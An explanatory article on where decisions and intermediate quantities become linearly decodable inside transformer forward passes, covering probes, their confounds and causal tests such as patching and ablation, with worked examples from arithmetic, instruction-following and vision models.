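# Where decisions become linearly decodable inside a transformer's forward pass

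## Token positions, layers, attention and linear probes

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. One run of this computation is called a forward pass. During the pass, the network represents each token as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises the vectors layer by layer. If the output depends on a decision, such as whether to refuse a request, the network must compute that decision somewhere among these vectors, and much interpretability research tries to find where. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact or a decision from a single vector.

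A successful probe shows that the decision is readable at a certain place in the network, but not whether the rest of the network uses it there. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from this difference between a decision being readable and being used.

### The grid

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common scheme splits into the tokens "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token's place in the text is its token position. The network looks up a learned vector for each token, and every layer then updates the vector at every position. The forward pass therefore produces a grid of vectors, with one for each token position at each layer.

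A layer adds to the vector it receives and does not overwrite it. The running total at one position is called the residual stream. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at position *i* and layer *ℓ* as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

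Here *a* is the output of the attention part of the layer and *m* the output of its feed-forward part. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell it out as a sum over earlier positions, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$a_i^{\ell} = \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, W^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1}$$

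A layer has several attention heads *h* working in parallel. Each head gives every position *j* a weight α, with the weights summing to one, and copies a weighted mixture of the vectors at those positions. The weights determine which positions the head copies from, and the matrix *W*, which is fixed after training, determines what part of each vector it copies. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, the vector for "bat" might start with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

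The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. It applies a nonlinear function to the vector at that position and adds the result back to the vector. Once attention has brought two pieces of information to the same position, the feed-forward part can combine them into a third.

The inner sum runs only over positions *j* up to *i*. This restriction, called the causal mask, means a token can take in information only from itself and earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities.

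### The earliest place for a verdict

Consider a short prompt, and count each word as one token:

> Rule: no dogs in the library. Case: Sam walked into the library with a **dog**. Violation?

The bold word marks the first position that could hold the verdict. One token earlier, at "a", the sentence could still end in "book".

The causal mask ensures that the vector at position *i* depends only on tokens up to and including *i*. This is true at layer 0, where the vector depends only on token *i* and its position, and it stays true at each later layer because the update at *i* uses nothing to its right. Two prompts that match through position *i* therefore have identical vectors there at every layer. If each "dog" prompt is paired with a "book" prompt that matches it through "a", a probe at "a" scores exactly 50%. If a probe does beat chance at such a position, earlier words must correlate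 with the labels, perhaps because the people who wrote the violating cases often used the same openings.

The other condition is that enough layers have run. Attention in layer *ℓ* copies vectors from layer *ℓ*−1, so a result computed at one position in layer *m* can reach another position in layer *m*+1 at the earliest. In the example, attention first has to add information from "no" to the vector at "dogs" in the rule, which takes one layer. In the next layer, attention can copy the result to "dog" in the case, and the feed-forward part can then match the animal against the ban. A cruder route would copy "no" and "dogs" to that position separately and need only one layer. Since both routes need at least one layer, layer 0 is too early to decode the decision.

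So a verdict is readable in a cell only if the tokens it needs come no later than that position and enough layers have passed to fetch and combine them. The model may still compute the verdict later than it could. At "dog", the next token to predict is a full stop, and the verdict doesn't help predict it. The model might not combine the rule and the case until the question mark or the last prompt token. In chat models, the last prompt token often belongs to the chat template, the fixed tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. If the case comes before the rule, the earliest position where the verdict could be readable is in the rule.

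### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector *h* by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For a yes-or-no label, the logistic form turns this sum into a probability:

$$P(\text{violation} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training finds the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make the known labels most probable, while the language model itself stays as it was. The difference-of-means form needs no such fitting. The researcher averages the vectors of the violating cases, averages those of the complying cases, and subtracts:

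$$w = \mu_{\text{violation}} - \mu_{\text{compliance}}$$

A case scores *w*·*h*, and a threshold halfway between the two averages separates the classes.

The two forms can point in different directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector along which a network stores a feature from the vector that best reads the feature out. Suppose a two-number vector *h* stores violation, *v*, along (1, 0) and rude wording, *r*, along (1, 1), where *v* and *r* are each 0 or 1. Then *h* = *v*(1, 0) + *r*(1, 1). The direction (1, −1) reads violation perfectly, since its dot product with *h* is *v*. If rudeness is equally common in both classes, the difference of means is (1, 0), which gives a score of *v* + *r*, so a rude complying case ties with a polite violation. However, (1, 0) is better for changing the vector, because adding it raises only violation. Adding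 (1, −1) adds two units of violation and removes one of rudeness.

Researchers test a probe on examples held out from its training. This is essential when the vectors have several thousand entries, because a linear classifier with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. Researchers also have to keep near-copies of an example on the same side of the split, or the probe can score well on test sentences just because they closely match training sentences.

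Accuracy depends on how common each class is. If nine in ten cases are labelled "complies", a probe that always predicts "complies" is 90% accurate. Many studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the two-number example, with all four combinations equally common, the difference of means has an AUROC of 0.875. AUROC doesn't depend on the classification threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC on a new dataset and still misclassify most cases because all the scores have shifted.

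To find where a decision is readable, researchers fit a separate probe at each layer and token position and compare their accuracy. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) applies this method across the layers of 21 models, at the last prompt token. The probes predicted the answer's location in the prompt, either which of 11 list positions held the requested entry or which of 7 positions held the relevant document. Their accuracy means little without the chance level for comparison, which is 9.1% for the list task and 14.3% for the document task.

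Linear probing is about ten years old. Ferrando and colleagues trace it to 2015 work on language by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, and to work on images by Alain and Bengio (2016) in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. They noted that this seemed paradoxical, because a layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it. The labels became easier to read because the format of the information changed. Similarly, all the positions in a transformer layer together cannot contain more information about the prompt than the layer before, and the words of the prompt already determine the verdict at layer 0. But a single position can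 gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions.

### Why a weighted sum might be enough

Linear probes can work even though the layers are highly nonlinear. Researchers usually explain this with the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks store features as directions in the space of vectors.

The leading explanation starts from the output. The probability of a token *y* after a context *x* is proportional to exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)), where *f*(*x*) is the final vector and *g*(*y*) is a vector belonging to the token. It follows that

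$$\log \frac{P(\text{king} \mid x)}{P(\text{queen} \mid x)} = f(x) \cdot \big(g(\text{king}) - g(\text{queen})\big)$$

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) consider contexts that leave gender open. If the odds of male against female in these contexts are the same for royalty as for everyone else, then king minus queen and man minus woman must have the same inner product with every such *f*(*x*). The two differences then point the same way within the space that these contexts span, so gender has a direction there. The odds seldom match exactly in real text, but the researchers prove, on a simplified version of the training problem, that gradient descent still aligns the differences when they don't.

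That argument covers the vector just before the output. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that probes tend to do best around the middle of the network, where no such theorem applies. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for traits such as refusal and sycophancy worked best at layer 15. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem.

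In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) make an argument that applies to the inner layers: attention copies vectors through a fixed matrix, so anything a later layer picks up through attention must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer with a nonlinear output stage on division modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached about 20%. In some training runs the vectors settled into a circular arrangement that suits modular arithmetic, and the probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

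The experiment is more persuasive than the theorem, which assumes that a linear map can recover the feature and doesn't show that this holds for a verdict on a rule. Feed-forward layers can respond to nonlinear codes, and Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the computation of attention weights may also be an exception.

As counterexamples to the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues cite models that place the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in an addition on a spiral. They also describe how much the choice of labels matters. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a decision is absent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is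 a family of hypotheses, which differ over which representations count as the same. Lee and colleagues want every claim to specify its model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems the more practical remedy.

### How a high score misleads

The most common confound is vocabulary. If violating cases contain "stole" and "hid" more often than complying ones, a probe can score well even if the activations don't encode a verdict. A text baseline, a classifier given only the words, measures how well they predict the label.

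Probes can also learn the task themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe has to memorise them word by word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. On vectors from ELMo, an older recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. This is a strong practical reason to prefer linear probes, though the 71.2% on random tags shows that they can memorise too.

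Some researchers have criticized the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it seem the least selective of those compared, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The vector contains the word, and the random label is a fixed function of the word, so the control is wrong to assume that the vector cannot contain the label.

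Current work often uses a looser version of this control. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes control tasks as random labels for the inputs, with the same subtraction. A better control scrambles the labels while leaving a suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for position. Its probes predict whether a vector from a model's written reasoning, patched into another run, will make that run's answer correct. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a vector's position. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The probes' AUROC exceeded that of the within-position shuffle by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. All 50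 probes at the layers the study focuses on beat this shuffle, so position alone does not explain their success.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, 2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from the vector at its position, in models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The probes were most accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate around mid-depth. Accuracy recovered somewhat in later layers, then fell again near the output. A decision probe that is accurate in the first few layers may therefore be detecting word identity.

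At layer 0, attention has not yet acted, so a probe at "dog" that already does well has learned a correlation between that word and violations. The question mark is the same token in every prompt, so a layer-0 probe on it should score at chance, unless the model adds position information at the input and the violating prompts are longer. If a probe on the question mark succeeds at higher layers, it is using information that attention carried from earlier tokens. That information may still be vocabulary from the case, so a layer-0 probe does not replace a text baseline. A comparison with an untrained network separately tests how much training contributed.

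The best score in a sweep over layers and positions tends to overstate the probe's accuracy. Suppose a sweep covers 30 layers and 20 positions, with each probe tested on 100 balanced examples. Even if there is no signal to decode, a typical score will differ from 50% by about five points, and the best of 600 independent scores would be near 65%. The real inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers and positions hold similar vectors, but the solution is still to choose the layer and position on one set of examples and report the score on another. Another problem arises when a probe is near perfect in many layers. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that "the best layer" is then an arbitrary choice among ties, so the choice of layer for any later experiment there is arbitrary too.

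### Four tests of use

Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a feature is linearly readable from whether later computation uses it. Probes test only readability. To test use, researchers intervene in the forward pass and observe the effect on the output.

In steering, researchers add a direction, often a difference of means, to the residual stream and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A change shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model relies on it when processing ordinary text. The added vector may be larger than anything the network produces on its own, and it may shift other features too.

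Activation patching replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Putting a feed-forward output from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from Italy to France. The test doesn't show which part of the vector caused the change, and later layers sometimes compensate for a patch and hide its effect. Patching a single direction is more specific, but it can change the output through a normally inactive pathway, as happened in work by Makelov and colleagues that Jiang cites.

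Attention blocking tests which token positions pass information to each other. It sets the attention weights from chosen tokens to chosen earlier tokens to zero in a range of layers and checks whether the output gets worse. Geva and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 and GPT-J with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". When they stopped the last position from reading the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and this effect came from earlier layers. Their further experiments suggest that early feed-forward layers first add facts about the subject to the vector at its last token, the relation ("is owned by") then moves to the last position, and attention finally brings the matching fact there. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the blocking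 with English and non-English prompts and found that the subject and relation are transferred in layers 10–20 for both.

Blocking an attention connection also changes the computation in other ways, because the remaining attention weights increase to make up for the one removed. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore compares the effect of blocking each connection with the effect of blocking others in the same layers. If blocking a connection has no effect, the information may have passed through an intermediate token instead.

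In ablation, researchers remove all or part of a vector, or replace it with an average, and measure how much worse the model's output becomes. A decline suggests that the output depended on what they removed. But removal also disrupts the model's other computations, and setting a vector to zero can put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) built a careful version of this test in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common class. They then had the model, BERT, predict words from what was left. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives percentages for words that BERT could see in its input.

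| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 |
| Named-entity type | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 |
| Start of phrase | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 |
| End of phrase | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 |

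Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how important the property was to BERT's word predictions. For example, probes identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% that always guessing the most common class would give. Yet removing phrase-boundary information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, and lowered it by about one point when the words were hidden. Part of speech clearly mattered to the predictions. The dependency result is harder to interpret, because the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting random dimensions lowered accuracy nearly as much.

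As a shortcut, many studies delete only the one direction their probe found. Jiang shows why this fails with a vector that stores the same answer twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*). Deleting the first entry makes the original probe useless, but a new probe can still read *y* from the second. The information remains either way, but performance collapses if later layers use the first entry and stays the same if they use the second.

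Trained networks behaved the same way. In a small transformer that tracked the nesting depth of brackets, deleting the probe's direction reduced task accuracy by nearly a third, yet a refitted probe was still perfect. Repeated deletion, as in Elazar and colleagues, gave different results from the shortcut. It reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while random deletions of equal size reduced it by under 3%. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, the layer where a probe decoded the variable best was several layers above the one where deleting the variable's direction harmed performance most.

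## Base-digit arithmetic: decodable quantities the model does not use

Arithmetic is a convenient place to test whether a network uses what a probe can read, because researchers can write down the correct procedure and list its intermediate results in advance. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained a small transformer on one such task. The prompt gives a number *N*, a base *B* and a digit position *D*, and the model must return the digit that *N* has at that position in base *B*:

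$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down, "mod *B*" means the remainder after division by *B*, and positions count from the right, starting at 0. For *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the power *B^D* is 16. The quotient 255/16 = 15.9375 rounds down to 15, and dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15. The answer is therefore 15, which matches the coefficient of 16 in 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. For *D* = 2, the power is 256, so the quotient is below 1 and the answer is 0, which the model writes as 00.

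Each digit is its own token. In the example prompt, N 2 5 5 B 1 6 D 1 O, the O marks the start of the answer. The output positions are the O, where the model predicts the first answer digit, and the position of that digit, where it predicts the second. The token that gives the value of *D* (here the last 1) comes after *N* and *B* and just before the output positions, so the causal mask allows its vector to hold all four quantities in the formula.

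The model has 10 layers and vectors of 384 entries. Darade and Thorat trained it three times from different random starting weights, on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. It averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base not seen in training.

### Where the quantities are decodable

If the model follows the formula step by step, the intermediate results should be readable somewhere, perhaps in order. Darade and Thorat fitted linear regressions at every position and layer and scored them by R², the share of a quantity's variation that the predictions account for. A perfect regression scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. They number the layers from 0, so "layer 0" means the vectors after the first layer, including its attention, has run.

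| Quantity | Most decodable at | R² of the probe | R² from *N*, *B* and *D* alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B^D* | *D* position, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| *N*/*B^D* | *D* position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| *N*/*B^D*, rounded down | *D* position, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Answer | second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The last column comes from a regression on the three input numbers themselves, which tests whether the targets are close to a weighted sum of the inputs. They aren't, so the probe results look like a staged computation, with the power first, the quotient two layers later and the answer at the end.

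Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. The probe data contained only about ten bases, so *B^D* took a few dozen distinct values, and a random split puts the same values in both the training and test folds. At the second output position, the input token is the first digit of the answer, which alone narrows the answer to a range of ten values.

### The same probes before training

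Darade and Thorat then ran the same probes on the three networks with their random, pre-training weights. The intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable, in some cases nearly as well as after training. To measure what training added, they calculated the fraction of the gap between the untrained R² and 1 that training closed. An increase from 0.94 to 0.96, for example, would close a third of the gap. For *B^D* at the *D* position, training closed 98% of the gap at layer 0. For the quotients at that position, it closed at most 32.8%, at layer 6. For the answer, it closed 89.1% at layer 9 of the second output position.

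A probe can find the quotient even in a network with random weights, because random attention still mixes the digits of *N* and *B* into the vector at *D*, and random feed-forward layers still apply nonlinear functions to the mixture. This produces 384 arbitrary functions of the three inputs, and a regression can often combine that many to approximate a smooth target. The untrained network can't do the task, so this quotient is not a step towards a correct answer. The same probe could succeed after training for the same reason, so a high score is poor evidence that the model learned to compute the quotient, although it doesn't show that the quotient goes unused.

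Probes often decode information that a model does not use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a BERT model with random weights classifies the sentiment of film reviews with better than trivial accuracy. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" responses because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper recommends comparing any finding with the same analysis on randomised networks, and twenty of these are enough for a test at the usual 5% level.

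*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports an extreme case from probing a network that builds candidate drug molecules. Probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and no property's score differed by more than 0.036. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had worked, but the probes were insensitive to what the network had learned.

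### What the output positions read

The untrained baseline does not show whether the trained model uses the quotient at the *D* position. Only the output positions come after that token, so anything stored there can affect the answer only if those positions attend to it. Darade and Thorat first blocked this attention in a growing range of layers, starting once from the first layer and once from the last.

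| Layers in which the output positions could not read *D* | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 0–9 (all) | 32.06% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

With the route fully blocked, the model is still right about a third of the time, roughly the accuracy expected from guessing which digit to report given *N* and *B*. When blocking starts at the deepest layers and extends towards earlier ones, most of the accuracy loss comes when it reaches layer 1. Attention in layer 1 reads the *D* vector as layer 0 left it, before the quotients are most decodable, and the output positions do not need anything they would read from layer 4 onwards.

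This result is inconclusive because the quotients are already fairly decodable early on, and because blocking the route removes everything it carries. The next experiments therefore replaced the route's content.

An attention head computes a key and a value from each vector it reads. The key helps set how much weight the position gets, and the head copies the value. Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values at the *D* position with those from a second prompt, the donor, but only for the output positions. They first did this in layer 1 alone, with donors that had the same *N* and *B* but a different *D*. The model then gave the donor's answer 67.63% of the time and its original answer 25.11% of the time. The rate of donor answers varied across the three networks (81%, 79% and 43%). Layer 1 therefore has considerable influence on the answer but does not fully determine it.

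The decisive experiment patched the route in every layer, using donor prompts that differed from the original only in *N*, only in *B* or only in *D*. In the worked example, the original answer is 15. A donor with *N* = 700 has a quotient of 43, rounded down, and 43 mod 16 is 11. If the output positions took the quotient from the *D* position, patching from this donor should change the model's answer to 11.

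| Donor differs only in | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| *B* | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| *D* | 0.00% | 99.84% |

The model kept its original answer every time the donor differed in *N* or *B*, and almost always switched when the donor differed in *D*. So although the vector at *D* contains quantities that depend on all three inputs, the output positions take only the value of *D* from it. They don't even use *B^D* from that vector, although training had closed nearly all of its gap. A gain over an untrained network therefore doesn't prove that the model uses a quantity either.

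Darade and Thorat found consistent evidence when they searched for a smaller set of attention connections that could still do the task. They kept about 20% of the candidate connections, counted layer by layer, and the model still answered 93.40% of the prompts correctly. In the connections shared by all three networks, *N*, *B* and *D* reached the output positions by separate paths and met only there.

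Darade and Thorat suggest that the quotient may be present at the *D* position as a by-product. A layer applies the same feed-forward weights at every position, so weights that learned to combine *N*, *B* and *D* at the output positions will do something similar elsewhere. The training data could explain why the model does not rely on this quotient. Training used all six orders of the three inputs, and in four of them *N* or *B* comes after *D*, so the causal mask prevents the quotient from being computed at the *D* position. A model that read the quotient from there would fail on those prompts.

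The result may not extend to a model trained on a single order. A 5-layer version gave the same pattern, but it used the same task and the same shuffled orders. The experiments also don't show how the output positions combine the three inputs once they have them. The model could still compute *B^D*, divide and round down at those positions. Darade and Thorat rule out its doing this at the *D* position and passing on the result.

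Another small-model experiment shows that whether a decodable quantity appears unused can depend on where researchers intervene. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets of several types, which requires finding the most recent bracket still open. Nesting depth and the distance between brackets were both decodable, yet deleting the few directions that encoded them barely affected accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random connection. However, when the researchers intervened on the vectors that determine the attention weights, they found that the depth and distance directions do help direct attention to the right bracket, a role the deletion test had missed.

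### Addition in larger models

Probes on full-size language models also find that quantities become decodable in stages. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on every layer of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, at the last token of prompts such as "Calculate: 45+23 = ". The form of the sum (larger number first, smaller first, or a number added to itself) was almost perfectly decodable by layer 14, even when a probe trained on two-digit numbers was tested on four-digit ones. Probes for the total, which had to choose among ten neighbouring values, were near chance until layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and approached 100% by layer 19. Carries became decodable at about the same depth. Probes for the separate digits of the result improved from the middle layers onwards and levelled off at high accuracy only after about layer 28. Yan also applied the unembedding matrix to the intermediate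 vectors to see what the model would output if it stopped at each layer. The correct answer first ranked top somewhere between layers 23 and 31.

Yan reads this as evidence that the model calculates the answer rather than recalling it, but acknowledges that the probes are correlational and don't show that the model uses any of these features. That caveat deserves more weight than the sequence of stages, because Darade and Thorat found an equally orderly sequence in a model that did not use the middle stages to reach its answer.

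There is better evidence about the route in a closely related model, Llama-3-8B. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, cut down its computation on sums such as *A* + *B* + *C*. They replaced the vector at each token after layers 0 to 14 with its average over many prompts that had the same token in that position. This preserves general processing of the prompt but erases information about the other numbers. They then let the last token attend to the others in layers 15 and 16 only, and blocked nearly all other attention between tokens from there on. The cut-down model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solved.

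So Llama, like the base-digit model, can bring the inputs separately to the position where it produces the answer and combine them there, without first computing *A* + *B* at an earlier token and passing on the subtotal. The timing fits Yan's probes for the total, whose performance rises sharply just as the operands arrive. However, the cut-down model kept at most 2% of the correct answers on short word problems and Python snippets, so those tasks need attention that it lacks.

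Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, measured how often models of this size do not use quantities that can be decoded from them. They examined 108 quantities, including digits, carries and partial products, at the equals sign in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia. Across models and layers, the quantities were decodable in 89% of cases. They then took 1,330 cases in which the values of a quantity formed a recognisable curve, such as a helix, and replaced that part of the vector with its average. In about 42% of these cases, this changed the score of the correct answer by at least 0.5 more than the same operation on random directions.

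Only 46 of the 1,330 passed every test in the study, but the tests covered more than whether the model uses a quantity. They also required strong evidence for a particular shape, or at least for a family of similar shapes, and evidence that the shape did not come from a related quantity. In multiplication, for example, the last digit of the answer depends entirely on the product of the factors' last digits, so a probe for one can succeed by reading the other. The 42% is a closer measure of use, though it depends on where one sets the threshold.

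### Weak decoding where the model depends on a token

So far, the probes have found information that the model doesn't use. A study of image recognition also found the reverse, information that the model uses but the probes miss. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer to count black shapes, from 1 to 10. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each as a token. It has no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the model predicts the count from the CLS vector after the last of its 12 layers.

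In the simplest experiment, one image contains shapes A and B, and the other contains only A. Huang and Chang copied the vector at A from the first image into the model's run on the second. When they did this in the middle layers, the model's count changed from 1 to 2. Since shape A is the same in both images, the vector at A must have contained information about the rest of the first image.

| Token | Middle layers | Final layers |
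|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | Patching changes the count; probe is weak | Patching has no effect; probe exceeds 90% |
| CLS | Patching has no effect; probe exceeds 90% | Patching changes the count |

Anyone who chose a token and layer by probe accuracy would have picked the wrong patch layers and credited CLS with control several layers too early. Huang and Chang tentatively explain the table by the direction of information flow. In the middle layers, attention is still copying from the object patches to CLS, so a change to a patch reaches CLS, while a change to CLS itself may not last because new information keeps arriving. By the final layers, the copying is over. For the last layer, this follows from the design, because the model predicts from CLS and no later attention remains to read the patches.

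The probes may have done poorly in the middle layers partly because they had to choose among ten counts, while the patch only had to change the model's answer from 1 to 2. A rough signal that there is another object would be enough for that. In larger images, when the donor image had three objects and the other had one, patching the shared object raised the count to 2 but never to 3, which suggests that the signal is rough. The probes also had fewer training examples than weights, since only three quarters of the 1,000 images were for training and each vector has 768 entries. A better-trained probe might have found more in the middle layers. The lack of training data doesn't explain the high scores in the final layers, and the 20 image pairs that Huang and Chang patched followed the same general pattern.

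### Magnitude in late layers

Language models may have a similar mismatch for the sizes of numbers. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, compared the vectors for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000. The distances between the vectors followed a roughly logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this pattern was clearest at layer 23.

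Cacioli then steered the model along a magnitude direction while it decided which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". At layer 5, where the logarithmic pattern was weaker, the direction shifted the model's choice 4.07 times as much as random directions did. At layer 23, the ratio was only 1.22. The late layers seem to encode magnitude in an orderly way that the model hardly uses for this comparison. If Llama fetches numbers for a comparison at about the same depth as for a sum, changing a number's own vector at layer 23 would come too late to have much effect, which could explain the lower ratio.

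This is weaker evidence than the base-digit experiment. Even at layer 5, steering moved the probability of the model's choice by only 2.8 percentage points. Cacioli's probe had 4,096 weights to fit 26 values, so it fitted them perfectly at every layer, and many other directions would have done the same. The comparison might also use late-layer magnitude nonlinearly or along a direction that Cacioli didn't try. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the contrast was much smaller, at 2.85 for layer 13 and 2.29 for layer 22, where the pattern was clearest.

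## Instructions and questions: when the deciding words are read

In the base-digit model, the output positions took the value of *D* from its token in the first few layers and did not depend on that token afterwards. Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, ran a similar test on language models. They looked for the layer after which the rest of the network no longer depends on the vector at the word that determines the task.

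### Swapping the keyword

In one of Pola and Balasubramanian's tasks, the prompt lists two key-value pairs, such as "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and then gives a keyword naming the field to return. The correct answer is "sigma" if the keyword is "glyph" and "orange" if it is "fruit". They ran both versions, then reran the "glyph" prompt with the keyword's vector at one layer replaced by the one from the "fruit" prompt. If the answer changes to "orange", computation after that layer still depends on the vector at the keyword's own position.

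The flip rate at layer *ℓ* is the share of the *N* prompts for which the swap produces the donor's answer:

$$\text{FlipRate}_{\ell} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_n^{(\ell)} = y_n^{\text{donor}}\right]$$

Here *ŷ* is the model's answer after the swap, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. A swap before the first layer must work because it amounts to changing the word in the prompt, so the informative result is the depth at which swaps stop working.

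To locate that depth, the researchers fitted a step to the flip rates. For every break that left at least two layers on each side, they added up the squared differences between each layer's flip rate and the average on its side of the break. They chose the break with the smallest total and defined the onset as the last layer before it. In an eight-layer model with flip rates of 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, a break after the fourth layer gives a total of about 0.02, while a break one layer earlier or later gives about 0.6, so the onset is the fourth layer.

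Pola and Balasubramanian tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Besides the key-value task, they used one about which of two speakers wanted to visit a named place and one about the first or last letter of a word. The onset layer varied with the task and the model, but in every case swaps at layers up to the onset usually flipped the answer and swaps at later layers rarely did. The fit would return an onset even for a smooth decline, so the sharp drop is better evidence than the fit.

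As a control, the researchers also swapped tokens from the content, such as the key-value pairs, and found no flips at any layer. This result was almost certain because, in their example prompts, the content is the same in both versions and comes before the keyword. The causal mask therefore makes the content's vectors identical in the two runs, so swapping them changes nothing. A better control would have swapped tokens after the keyword, where the vectors differ.

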